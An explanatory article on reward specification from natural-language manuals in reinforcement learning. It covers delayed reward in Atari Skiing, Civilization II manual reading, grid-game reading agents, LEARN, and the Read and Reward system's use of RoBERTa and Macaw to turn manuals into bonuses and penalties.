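# Reward specification from natural-language manuals

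## What does it mean to take a reward from a manual?

Reward specification from natural-language manuals is a group of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. A language model reads text written for people, such as a video game's instruction booklet, and the system turns what the model extracts into the numerical reward the program learns from. More commonly, a programmer writes the reward by hand, or the task supplies one, such as the game score. Writing a reward by hand takes work and is easy to get wrong, and a reward supplied by the task may arrive so rarely that the program learns little from it. A manual often already describes what the player is trying to do and what to avoid.

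### Agents, rewards and returns

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent observes a state (a description of the current situation), chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. The definition uses the expected sum because chance can make the same policy earn different amounts on different runs.

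The Atari 2600 game Skiing illustrates these terms. The player steers a skier down a slope through a series of gates, each a pair of flags. The Farama Foundation's *Skiing* page, which documents the emulated version that researchers use, lists three actions (do nothing, right, left) and describes the observation as a screen image 210 pixels high and 160 wide. One image does not show which way the skier is moving, so experimenters usually combine several. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) uses the four most recent frames as the state. A policy for Skiing is then a rule that takes four frames and returns one of the three actions.

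An agent also needs a way to weigh rewards that arrive at different times. The usual one is the discounted return, which Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, justify by the assumption that distant rewards matter less than immediate ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer normally fixes in advance. When γ is near 0, only the next few rewards count, and when it is near 1, distant rewards keep almost all their value.

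In a three-step game with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent picks up a coin worth 1 point, then earns nothing, then opens a chest worth 5. The return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05. If the game instead gives all 6 points at the last step, the total is the same, but the return falls to 0.81 × 6 = 4.86 and no reward marks the step at which the agent picked up the coin.

### Sparse and delayed reward

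A reward is sparse when it is zero at almost every step. According to the *Reward Function* page for MiniHack, a collection of dungeon tasks, an agent typically gets +1 by default for reaching the staircase down, loses 0.01 for a step that wastes a move, such as walking into a wall, and gets 0 otherwise. An agent that starts with random moves may play many episodes (complete runs of the task) before it finds the stairs, and until then it has no evidence that one route is better than another.

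A reward is delayed when it arrives long after the actions that earned it. In the most extreme case, the whole reward comes at the end of the episode. The game Skiing is the standard example. It gives a five-second penalty for each missed gate but adds these penalties only when the skier reaches the bottom. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes the entire reward as arriving at the end, whereas *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* says the agent also receives a small negative reward at every step for elapsed time. That negative reward is the same whether the skier has just cleared or missed a gate, so either way the agent learns nothing about gates until the run is over.

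Trial and error is slow under these conditions, partly because of discounting. A reward d steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power d in the return. A near-optimal Skiing run lasts about 500 steps. With γ = 0.99, a common setting for Atari games, a five-second penalty at the end of the run for missing a gate near the top counts as about 0.03 seconds when the agent makes the mistake. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* therefore puts the lowest workable γ at about 1 − 1/500, which preserves roughly 37 per cent of the penalty. Even this can fail, because an agent can shrink the penalty further by delaying it. A very slow run lasts about 4,500 steps, over which the same γ reduces the penalty to around a ten-thousandth of its size. The discounted return can then favour a slow run, even though the aim of the game is to finish quickly.

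The other difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which actions caused the result. A penalty total of 25 seconds shows that the skier missed five gates, but not which five or which turns were to blame. *KPHarness* (2026), on agents that play long games, illustrates the problem with a rule that gives every recorded choice in a successful episode a share of the success bonus, discounted by its distance from the end. Useless choices receive a share too, and the paper notes that such credit records only "association with successful execution". It takes many episodes to separate the choices that helped from those that were merely present. On two toy tasks that gave a reward only at the end, *Highway Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that some classical methods needed exponentially more trials as the delay grew.

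DeepMind's Agent57 (Badia et al.) was the first system to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. It passed the benchmark last on Skiing, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Skiing scores are negative times in hundredths of a second. Random play scores about −17,098, the human benchmark is −4,337, and the best possible score is −3,272.

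How much training an agent needs to learn from a delayed reward depends heavily on the algorithm, so Agent57's 78 billion frames are not a fixed requirement. A year later, *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* reported a score of −3,697 with less than a thousandth of Agent57's computation, using a γ of about 1 − 1/5,000 that the experimenters had tuned for this one game. An older learning rule under the same settings scored −29,751, far worse than random play. The new method in *Highway Reinforcement Learning* solved its two toy tasks in 20 and 100 episodes, and longer delays did not visibly slow it. Still, all of these agents had to learn from experience that missing a gate is bad, which a person who has read the manual knows before the first run.

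### Adding rewards along the way

Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate steps, called auxiliary rewards, so that the agent does not have to wait for the final outcome. The idea is old but still in use. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) applies it to the intermediate reasoning of a language model. In Skiing, an obvious choice is a small auxiliary reward each time the skier clears a gate.

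Such rewards can come from experience. In *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021), a network learned to estimate how much each earlier state contributed to later reward, and the agent received those estimates as its reward. On Skiing, the agent trained only on these estimates, without the game's own reward, and solved the game in under 1.5 billion steps. More often a person writes the auxiliary reward, which is easy to get wrong. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tried to make a skier go between the flags by adding a reward based on its horizontal distance to the two flags ahead. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there, so the paper added a second reward, for speed. Potential-based shaping, a restricted form of auxiliary reward, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but an arbitrary bonus may change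 it.

A manual offers a third source of auxiliary rewards, available before the agent has played at all.

### What a manual contains

Atari manuals are two or three pages long, and only part of that text concerns reward. The Farama Foundation page for Skiing refers readers to the original manual for scoring details. In *Read and Reap the Rewards*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023) ran a question-answering model over several of these manuals, and most of the examples below come from the text the model was given.

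| Kind of content | Example | Bearing on reward |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Reach the bottom of the hill in the fastest time (Skiing) | Defines success for the whole run |
| Rules | A skier who hits an obstacle loses time (Skiing) | Identifies events that have consequences |
| Scoring | The score is the elapsed time at the end of the run (Skiing) | Gives the unit of success and sometimes the amounts |
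| Controls | Left and right steer the skier (Skiing) | None directly; describes the available actions |
| Advice | Stay close to an energy pill before eating it, and tease the ghosts (Ms. Pac-Man) | Describes a way of succeeding, which may or may not deserve payment |
| Irrelevant matter | Trademark notices; "Have fun and god bless!" | None |

Turning the manual's objective into a reward helps little by itself. In Skiing, "Reach the bottom in the fastest time" produces a reward only at the bottom, which is the delayed reward the agent already had. Rewards for intermediate steps have to come from reading the rules in light of the objective. Wu and colleagues point out that the Skiing manual never states that hitting a tree lowers the final reward. A reader has to infer this from two separate remarks, that obstacles slow the skier down and that the aim is to finish quickly.

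Advice is the awkward category because it describes how to achieve a goal, and Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, hold that a goal should specify only what the designer wants to achieve. An agent rewarded for staying close to an energy pill might hover beside one and leave the maze uncleared. But advice often concerns intermediate steps that the objective does not cover, so a system that discards it loses some of the most useful sentences in the manual.

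### Policy input, plans and reward

One way to use such text is to feed it to the policy. The program encodes the words as numbers and gives them to the agent along with the screen. The agent learns how the words bear on its choices from the environment reward, which is the reward that the task itself supplies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) describes a game whose text labels the spider "randomly moving enemy" and the scorpion "an enemy who chases you".

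Text can also supply a plan. In one approach, each sentence of a walkthrough becomes a subtask, and the agent works through the subtasks in order. In another approach, a search procedure uses the manual to help compare possible moves.

The third use, and the subject here, is to compute a reward from the text. *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) describes a method that generates auxiliary rewards from written instructions, but the method must first be trained on recorded play paired with instructions. A large language model can often interpret a manual without such pairs.

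Whether the manual serves only as an input or also shapes the reward affects what happens when the program misreads it. If the text is only an input, the environment reward is unchanged, so an agent that acts on a misreading scores badly and can learn to ignore the text. But when a misreading enters the reward, the agent is rewarded for acting on it. However, a policy trained with a reward from the manual no longer needs the manual after training, because its content is already built into the policy's behaviour.

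### From text to reward in four stages

The route from prose to reward has four stages, which the Read and Reward system of Wu and colleagues lays out plainly:

1. Read the text. A language model finds the passages that matter for play, for example what happens when the skier hits a tree.
2. Judge the event. A model decides whether the event is good or bad for a player who wants to win. Hitting a tree is bad.
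3. Detect the event. During play, an event detector decides at each step whether the skier has just hit a tree.
4. Pay the reward. If the detector reports the event, the program adds a fixed amount to the agent's reward, positive for a good event and negative for a bad one.

Some systems use one model for several stages, but the work remains the same. In symbols, let w(e) be the payment for event e, and let d(e, t) be 1 if the detector reports that event at step t and 0 if it does not. The agent then learns from

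r(t) = environment reward(t) + Σ w(e) × d(e, t),

where the sum runs over all the events that the program took from the text. The formula contains the detector's report of the event and not the event itself. Training pushes the agent towards whatever makes this sum large, whether or not that matches what the manual's writer meant.

A fault at any stage therefore changes what the agent is trained to do. If the reading stage overlooks the sentence about trees, the reward has no penalty for hitting them, and the agent loses only the time that a crash takes in the game. If a wrong judgement flips the sign of w(e), the agent is rewarded for crashing. If the detector catches only half of the collisions, a penalty of 5 becomes 2.5 on average, and if the misses are systematic, the agent can learn to crash where the detector fails. The rule for when to give the reward can also be wrong, even if every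 earlier stage is right. Suppose a gate is worth +5, and the program gives that reward at every step the skier spends in the gate instead of once per gate. A skier can then collect 500 by waiting in one gate for 100 steps, but only about 100 by racing through 20 gates.

Some faults arise between stages because two stages use the same word differently. Wu and colleagues describe the aim of Skiing as to "hit" the gates, meaning to pass through them. In the Farama Foundation description, a skier who hits a gate has run into it and has to get up again. A model could correctly label hitting gates as good in the first sense, while the detector that triggers the reward registers contact between skier and flag. The agent would then earn a bonus for colliding with the poles but not for passing cleanly between them.

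The environment reward can correct such errors if it is large enough and arrives soon enough. In a game like Skiing, that reward doesn't reflect gates until the run ends, so for hundreds of steps the agent's only signal about them is the text-derived reward.

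## How did programs use manuals before large language models?

Deriving a reward from a manual requires reading it. Before large language models, either a person did the reading or a program learned what the words meant by playing. For *Playing Atari Ball Games with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Huang and Barbu (2019) read the Atari Tennis manual themselves. The manual explains that the angle of a shot depends on where the ball meets the racket, so they designed a menu of shots for the agent, defined by distance from the net and point of contact. They also cite an experiment in which reading the manual beforehand raised human players' average score in a first game of Frostbite from 356 to 1,848. Other researchers tried to give programs a similar advantage without a human reader.

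### A program that reads the Civilization II manual

In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2012), Branavan, Silver and Barzilay gave a program the official manual for Civilization II, a strategy game in which players build cities, develop technologies and fight for control of a map. The article extends work they first presented in 2011.

The Civilization II manual has 2,083 sentences on the rules, the user interface and basic strategy, including advice to build a city on plains or grassland with a river running through it. A program without the manual would have to discover this by founding cities in many places and seeing how the games turned out. That is slow because a player controls about 18 units with about 15 possible actions each, or roughly 10²¹ combinations per turn. To keep the problem manageable, the program chose each unit's action separately.

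It made its choices by Monte-Carlo search, a method that estimates how good an action is by playing simulated games, called roll-outs, from the current position. At each step of the real game, the program worked as follows:

1. It copied the current position and simulated the next 20 steps against the game's built-in opponent.
2. For each action it considered in the simulation, a neural network picked the one sentence in the manual that seemed most relevant. The network then labelled each word in that sentence as describing an action, describing a state of the game, or background.
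3. The network combined the labelled words with information about the game to estimate the action's value. The program usually took the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.
4. At the end of the roll-out, the program divided its own game score by the opponent's. It adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to that ratio.
5. After 500 roll-outs, the program played the action with the best average result in the real game. It then discarded what the network had learned and started again from the new position.

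The estimate in the third step has the form

Q(s, a) = w · f(s, a, y, z),

where s is the position, a the action, y the chosen sentence and z the labels on its words. The function f turns these into a long list of features, and w gives each feature a weight. One feature is active when the action is to irrigate and the sentence contains "irrigate" as an action word. Another is active when the sentence contains "city" as a state word and the unit is near a city. If R is the score ratio at the end of a roll-out, learning changes each weight in proportion to

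(R − Q) × the effect of that weight on Q.

When irrigating near a city leads to a better result than the network estimated, the weights on the features involved rise. The same error also trains the network to choose sentences and label words, so nobody had to mark the useful sentences in advance.

The program therefore used the text to estimate Q, while the reward R came entirely from the game's scores. The program received no reward for following the manual, so it could learn to ignore bad advice.

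The program also did not have to recognise objects on a screen, because it received the terrain, rivers, cities and units as labelled data. Of the game's 256 text labels, 135 also appeared as words in the manual, which gave the network ready-made links between text and game. Without those links, the program still won 49.0 per cent of its games within 100 steps, compared with 53.7 per cent for the full system.

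### What the scrambled manual shows

Branavan and colleagues ran 200 games of 100 steps for each version of the program, and counted a game as won only if the program conquered the whole map within those 100 steps. This is a demanding test, since the built-in opponent never did so when playing against itself. They also ran 100 full-length games for three of the versions.

| Version of the program | Wins within 100 steps | Wins in full-length games |
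|---|---|---|
| Game information only | 17.3% | 24.8% |
| Game information with latent variables | 26.1% | 31.5% |
| Scrambled manual | 40.3% | Not reported |
| Real manual | 53.7% | 65.4% |

The latent variables are extra hidden units that let the network represent more complicated relations between features of the game. The comparison includes them because the manual-reading network was larger than the simplest version, and a larger network might win more often even without the manual.

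As a stricter control, the experimenters shuffled the positions of all the words in the manual, which destroyed the sentences but kept the vocabulary, word frequencies and network size the same. The program given this scrambled manual won 40.3 per cent of its games, 14.2 percentage points more than the version with latent variables and no text. The real manual added another 13.4 points. The program therefore got about half of the manual's apparent benefit without any readable sentences, probably because the larger network had more features to work with.

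The remaining 13.4 points are the best evidence that the program used the manual's content. They may understate the manual's value, because a scrambled sentence containing "irrigate" can still point the network towards irrigation. Grammar also mattered. Without information about which words in a sentence depend on which, the program won 39.6 per cent of its games, about the same as with the scrambled text.

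No scrambled version played the full-length games, so the gap between 65.4 and 31.5 per cent in those games combines the effects of the text and the larger network. The full-game figures replace higher ones from the earlier publications. A bug had crashed the game more often when the program was losing, which inflated the win rates of every version.

The manual helped mainly at the start of the game. To test whether the network was choosing relevant sentences, the experimenters mixed the manual with an equal number of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The network chose a sentence from the manual 94.2 per cent of the time in the first 25 steps, but only 71.8 per cent over the whole 100. After the opening it also relied more on features of the game and less on the text. Branavan and colleagues attribute this to the manual, which is written for first-time players and offers little strategy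 for later stages. A program that used the manual for only the first 50 steps won 53.3 per cent of its games, about the same as one that used it throughout.

The approach was hard to apply to other games. It needed a simulator that could save and reload positions, and 100 steps took about three hours on a desktop computer. Wu and colleagues also point out that many of its features were handcrafted for Civilization II.

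### Learning to read across many small games

Other researchers wanted agents that could read about an unfamiliar game and play it well without a long search at every move. They built simple grid games with short accompanying texts, and the agents learned what the texts meant from the rewards they earned across many games.

Narasimhan, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2017), in *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paid online workers to watch recorded play and describe the objects they saw, for example "Red scorpion that moves up and down". The program received each description already matched to its object. It represented the object by two lists of numbers, one learned for that object and one computed from its description. A network that imitates planning then used both lists to estimate the value of each action. If the program had learned in one game that things that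 chase the player are dangerous, it could use a similar description to recognize a dangerous new object in another game.

The text mostly made early learning faster. When agents moved from the game Bomberman to Boulderchase, the planning network with text averaged 5.37 points over its first 50,000 steps, compared with 3.77 without text. After long training the two were about equal, at 12.08 and 12.22. A simpler network without the planning component initially scored slightly lower with the text than without it, so the benefit depended on how the agent used the descriptions.

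*RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) set a harder reading task. Its game, Read to Fight Monsters, generates a new document from templates for every episode. Suppose the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest. The agent must learn from the document that goblins belong to that team, see that the goblin on the grid is a fire goblin, and read that "fanatical" weapons defeat fire monsters. It must then pick up the fanatical sword and attack the goblin, while avoiding a second monster and a useless weapon. It receives +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Because the teams and weaknesses change between episodes, the agent cannot succeed by memorising them.

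Training began with 100 million frames on the simplest version of the game, followed by 50 million on each of three harder ones. Agents needed this sequence to do well on the hardest version with a six-by-six grid, where they won 65 per cent of their training games after completing it but only 23 per cent when they started there directly. They won 55 per cent of games with monster teams and weaknesses that they had not met in training. That is a modest result, because an agent can win about half its games on the simplest version by picking up a random weapon and attacking the right monster. Human players solved the game consistently.

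Read to Fight Monsters also made the task much easier for its agents. Each grid cell contained words such as "fire goblin", identical to those in the document, so the agents did not have to learn which object a word named.

Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021) removed that help in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. In their game, Messenger, the agent must collect a message and take it to a goal without touching an enemy. The grid shows arbitrary symbols, and the manual is a few sentences drawn from 5,316 that online workers wrote. The same object may appear in the manual as a "plane", a "jet" or a "flying machine", and its role changes between games.

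Their network, EMMA, learns which sentence belongs to which symbol. It compares the symbol with every sentence and represents the object as a weighted mixture,

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ,

where vᵢ is a list of numbers summarising what sentence i conveys about the object's role, and aᵢ is the weight on that sentence. The weights add up to 1, and the better a sentence matches the symbol, the larger its weight. At first the matches are arbitrary. If the manual states that the mage has the message, and the agent earns a reward for touching a certain symbol, training strengthens the link between that symbol and "mage". Over many games such links become reliable enough for the agent to use a new manual.

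Messenger has three stages. EMMA won 85 per cent of unfamiliar games in each of the first two but 10 per cent in the third, which adds duplicate objects that the agent can tell apart only by their movement. For example, a fleeing mage may be the goal while a chasing mage is an enemy. A version given the correct match between sentences and objects won 80 per cent, so the difficulty lay mainly in connecting descriptions of movement with what happened on the grid. A human expert won 84 per cent, although the expert's display named the objects.

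A program could also do well in training without learning to read the manual. The network from Read to Fight Monsters won 94 per cent of its training games on the second stage of Messenger but 0.3 per cent of unfamiliar games. It had memorised which objects played which roles.

### Why these agents could not use ordinary manuals

These agents learned language from reward, so they needed many games whose texts shared a vocabulary but differed in ways that affected play. Messenger supplied 44 training games and 2,863 training sentences for a world of only 12 kinds of object. Training took up to 12 hours on the first stage, 48 on the second and 72 on the third, and EMMA could not learn the second stage without starting on the first. An Atari game has one manual and fixed rules. An agent that plays only that game gets the same text every time, so it can learn the game directly and has little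 reason to learn what the words mean.

The texts were also much easier to use than a real manual. A Messenger manual averages 30 to 60 words, and almost every sentence describes one object and its role. An Atari manual is far longer and less orderly, and the agent has to connect its words to moving shapes in an image instead of to symbols on a grid.

Wu and colleagues tried EMMA's way of representing objects with real Atari manuals, and it did not improve their agent. They blame the complexity and variety of the language, though the change from a grid to a screen image could have contributed. EMMA already depended on some outside knowledge of English through BERT, a language model trained beforehand on ordinary text. Hanjie and colleagues found BERT critical because the workers named the same object in so many ways.

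### The first rewards made from language

In all the systems so far, the reward came from the game. Two other projects, from 2017 and 2019, used language to create additional rewards and tested the idea on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player explores rooms, climbing ladders and avoiding enemies, and scores nothing until reaching a key in the first room. One wrong step on the way can be fatal. A standard learning algorithm scored 0 even after more than 200 million frames.

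In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017) gave their agent an ordered list of instructions such as "Climb down the ladder" and "Jump to the rope". They played through the game several times and saved 15,000 frames for training. They wrote a program that located objects on the screen and labelled each short sequence of frames with the instructions that sequence satisfied. From these examples, one network learned to turn a pair of frames into a vector (a list of numbers), and another learned to turn an instruction into a vector.

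During play, the system multiplied the two vectors entry by entry and added up the results, an operation called the dot product. A positive total meant that the agent had completed the current instruction:

r(t) = game reward(t) + b, if u(last two frames) · v(current instruction) > 0
r(t) = game reward(t), otherwise.

Here u and v are the two networks, and b is a small bonus. After giving the agent the bonus, the system moved on to the next instruction. The agent also received the current instruction as an input, so the language affected both its reward and its policy.

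After 10 million frames the agent scored 500, while the best of seven other methods scored 76.4. After 60 million frames it scored 3,500, beating the top score of 2,500 on a public leaderboard at the time. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the other agents had no instructions. A method that rewarded agents for exploring had scored 6,600 in its best run, after 100 million frames and without any language.

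It is also unclear how much the wording contributed. In a preliminary experiment, the same researchers rewarded the agent for reaching hand-picked locations, without using language. That agent averaged 400 points and regularly left the first room, so much of the later success may have come from the sequence of intermediate targets. Language did make the targets reusable, since the networks could still detect when the agent had completed an instruction in the second room after training without any frames from that room.

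*Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes the other system, LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network). The experimenters cut 20 recordings of people playing the game into 2,708 three-second clips and collected 6,870 written descriptions from online workers. They then trained a network on this data to tell whether a description matched a piece of play. For negative examples, they paired play with the wrong description or paired a description with random actions.

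LEARN does not look at the screen. It receives only the fraction of time the agent has spent on each of the 18 possible actions. For the instruction "Jump over the skull while going to the left", it can learn that jumping and moving left should be frequent, but it has no information about the skull. From these fractions, the network calculates the probability that the play is related to the instruction and subtracts the probability that it is unrelated. If the result at step t is φ(t), the language reward is

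R_lang(t) = γφ(t) − φ(t − 1).

The agent receives a reward for becoming more consistent with the instruction and a penalty for becoming less so. With γ = 0.99, a rise in φ from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a reward of 0.295, and a fall back to 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.302, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. Because this is potential-based shaping, the language reward does not change which policy is best. The system multiplies the language reward by an adjustable constant and adds it to the game's reward.

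The experimenters tested LEARN on 15 tasks. In each, the agent earned +1 for getting from a fixed starting point to a fixed goal. Over 500,000 steps, agents with the language reward successfully completed an average of 1,529 episodes, compared with 903 for agents without it. That is 69 per cent more, although the paper gives the improvement as 60 per cent. Learning was significantly faster on 11 tasks, slower on one and no different on three. The task with slower learning had descriptions such as "Jump once then down". The network handled "jump" poorly, probably because people use the same word for jumping straight up, to the left and to the right, which are three different actions.

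*Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) replaced LEARN's action counts with frames from the game, which raised the average only a little, from about 1,500 successes to about 1,760. Action counts may have been nearly enough because most objects in Montezuma's Revenge allow only one kind of interaction, so an agent that climbs down is almost certainly on a ladder or a rope.

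Neither project used a manual, and both relied on instructions from people who knew the route. Kaplan and colleagues wrote 21 instructions for the first room alone, and LEARN's came from workers who described a run that had already reached the goal. Both systems also needed thousands of labelled examples from the game before they could interpret the instructions. A manual gives the aims and rules but seldom the route, and it comes without labelled recordings. To get a reward from a manual, a program must be able to interpret English before it starts to play, and it must determine without help which events to reward. Wu and colleagues used pretrained language models for both tasks in Read and Reward.

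## How does a language model turn a manual into rewards and penalties?

Read and Reward passes an Atari manual through two pretrained language models. The first finds passages about the aim of the game and the objects in it. The second decides whether touching each object would help a player win, and a fixed rule converts that decision into a bonus or a penalty. Neither model was trained on Atari games, so the system doesn't need the labelled recordings that earlier language-based rewards depended on.

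Wu and colleagues believe this was the first system to improve a reinforcement learning agent automatically with real manuals written for people. They tried it on four games: Skiing, Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall.

The method used two models because manuals posed two problems. A whole manual was too long for the language models available. The relevant remarks were also often indirect, so a program still had to work out what they meant for a player after finding them.

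### Finding answers in the manual

The reading model is RoBERTa-large, in a version trained on a collection of reading-comprehension questions. It performs extractive question answering, which means that it answers a question by copying a run of words from the passage. RoBERTa can read only a few hundred words at a time, so the system cuts the manual into chunks that fit. It then asks four questions, the same for every game:

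- What is the objective of the game?
- How to succeed in the game?
- How to score at the game?
- Who are your enemies?

For each word in a chunk, the model estimates the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which can be parts of words.) It then returns the run of words from position i to position j with the highest value of

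p_start(i) × p_end(j),

where the end cannot come before the start.

Suppose a chunk contains the sentence "A skier who hits a tree loses time", and the question is what happens when the player hits a tree. With invented probabilities, three of the candidates might compare as follows:

| Candidate answer | p_start | p_end | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| loses time | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| hits a tree loses time | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
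| hits a tree | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The model returns "loses time".

Copying keeps the model from inventing rules, but also from combining remarks that are far apart. The system simply joins the answers from different chunks, which can let in irrelevant text. For example, its answer about the aim of Skiing starts with reaching the bottom of the hill quickly and ends with "Have fun and god bless!", which probably came from a chunk that didn't answer the question.

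### Choosing which objects to ask about

The four general questions reveal little about particular objects, so the system also picks ten important object words from the manual. It does this with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a standard way to find words that are typical of one document. A common version gives each word the score

n × log(N / d),

where n is the number of times the word appears in the document, N is the number of documents in a comparison collection, and d is the number of those documents that contain the word. A word scores highly if it is frequent in this document and rare elsewhere.

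In a hypothetical collection of 50 game manuals, each word in the Skiing manual is scored by multiplying its count there by the natural logarithm of 50 divided by the number of manuals that contain it. "The" appears 60 times but occurs in all 50 manuals, so it scores 60 × ln(50/50) = 0. "Player" appears 12 times and occurs in 40 manuals, so it scores about 2.7. "Tree" appears 6 times but occurs in 5 manuals, so it scores about 13.8, the highest of the three.

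The method finds distinctive words, which are not always the ones that matter most for reward. An object that the manual mentions once may miss the top ten even if touching it ends the game. TF-IDF also counts synonyms separately. Wu and colleagues note that a manual may warn against hitting an obstacle in one place and getting "wrapped around a tree" in another. "Obstacle" and "tree" then each get a lower score than a single name for the same danger would.

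For each of the ten words, the system fills in the template "What happens when the player hit a <object>?" and RoBERTa searches the manual for an answer. The system discards questions without answers and joins the remaining questions and answers into a short text called the context. The context for "tree" contains the general questions and answers about Skiing, followed by the question and answer about trees.

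### From answers to a reward

The second model, Macaw, is a larger question-answering model that reasons better. Wu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3 was generally more flexible and explained its answers better, but they chose Macaw because it was faster and open-source.

Macaw receives the context and one more question: "Should you hit a <object of interaction> if you want to win?" It doesn't write a reply. Instead, it gives a score to each of two permitted answers, Yes and No, and the system compares them:

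w(object) = +5, if score(Yes) > score(No)
w(object) = −5, if score(No) > score(Yes).

If the model only generates text, the system could instead compare the probabilities of the words "Yes" and "No". When the event detector registers during play that the agent has touched the object, the system adds w(object) to the agent's reward.

This rule discards the model's confidence. The penalty is the same whether Macaw assigns No a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. There is also no neutral answer, so an object that doesn't affect the game still results in a bonus or a penalty for the agent.

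### Two examples: trees and ghosts

In Skiing, the system has to infer that trees are bad from the manual's separate remarks about losing time and finishing quickly. RoBERTa can copy both remarks but can't connect them. The context brings them together, so that Macaw receives something like this:

> The objective is to reach the bottom of the hill in the fastest time. When the player hits a tree, the player loses time. Should you hit a tree if you want to win?

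Macaw then has to recognise that losing time works against finishing quickly. If it does, No gets the higher score and w(tree) = −5.

The remark about losing time would not be enough by itself, because a delay might be harmless or even useful in a game where the aim is to survive as long as possible. The system therefore includes the general answers in the context for every object.

Penalising contact with ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man requires less inference. The player moves through a maze eating pellets while ghosts chase her. In Wu and colleagues' published example, RoBERTa's answer to three of the general questions is the same sentence, "The player earns points by eating pellets and avoiding ghosts." The answer to what happens when the player hits a ghost is "She gets gobbled up". Both answers favour No, so the agent receives a penalty of 5 for touching a ghost.

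### When a ghost is worth eating

A few special pellets in the maze temporarily reverse this rule. The official manual calls them energy pills, and they are also known as power pellets. After Ms. Pac-Man eats one, the ghosts turn blue for a short time and she can eat them for extra points. The right reward for touching a ghost therefore depends on the current state of the game, s:

w(ghost, s) = +5, if the ghost is edible in s
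w(ghost, s) = −5, otherwise.

Read and Reward assigns each object one fixed number, such as w(ghost) = −5. Suppose the player eats four blue ghosts and is later caught by a dangerous one. A state-dependent rule that gives +5 for eating a blue ghost and −5 for being caught by a dangerous one totals 4 × 5 − 5 = 15, while the fixed rule totals 5 × (−5) = −25. The fixed rule therefore trains the agent to avoid ghosts even when they are worth points.

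Still, "No" is probably the better of the two answers. Ghosts are dangerous most of the time, and an agent that always avoids them lives longer and can eat more pellets.

The exception was easy to find in the texts. Wu and colleagues' summary of the game opens with the same sentence that RoBERTa extracted from Wikipedia. The rule about power pellets comes two sentences into that summary, so RoBERTa may have stopped extracting text just before the information the system needed.

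RoBERTa did extract hints of the exception from the official manual. One answer mentions "trying to gobble up the ghosts". Another advises staying close to an energy pill before eating it and teasing the ghosts, which makes sense only if the player can then eat them. Macaw could have used these hints, but the system would have reduced its answer to a single Yes or No. The system also did not locate energy pills on the screen, so it would have needed another way to detect when the exception applied.

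### What one question about hitting leaves out

The judging question has only one verb, which suits some games better than others. Breakout's official manual explains that the player scores by hitting bricks, so Macaw could reasonably answer Yes for "brick". But the ball hits the bricks, and the system ignores any contact that does not involve the player's paddle. A Yes for "brick" therefore has no effect, though the agent can still earn a useful bonus when the paddle touches the ball.

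Tennis has a similar problem. RoBERTa extracted the manual's good advice to aim shots precisely and hit them out of the opponent's reach. The value of a shot depends on where the ball goes and where the opponent is standing, but a bonus for touching the ball is the same for a winning shot and one that goes straight back to the opponent.

The system also ignores differences in value between events. In Ms. Pac-Man, bonus fruit is worth more points than an ordinary pellet, but a Yes for either would give the same reward of +5.

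The system reduces the whole manual to one of only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of verdicts, since there are ten objects and two possible answers for each. The result is easy for a person to check because its ten signs fit on a single line, but it can't represent conditions or amounts.

### The official manual and Wikipedia

Wu and colleagues also tried the "Gameplay" section of each game's Wikipedia article in place of the official manual. For Ms. Pac-Man the Wikipedia section was less than four lines long, compared with two pages for the manual. The outputs for the four general questions show how much RoBERTa found in each source:

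| Game | From the official manual | From Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 3 answers: the aim, advice on controlling the skis, and scoring by elapsed time | 1 answer: the aim |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3 answers: the aim mixed with advice, an instruction to score as much as possible, and the enemies mixed with advice | 3 answers, all the same sentence |
| Tennis | 2 answers: advice on aiming shots, and the rule for winning a set | 2 answers, both the same sentence |
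| Breakout | 3 answers, mostly about destroying walls and scoring points | 2 answers, both about knocking down bricks |

The official manuals produced 11 answers out of a possible 16, and Wikipedia produced 8, several of them repeats.

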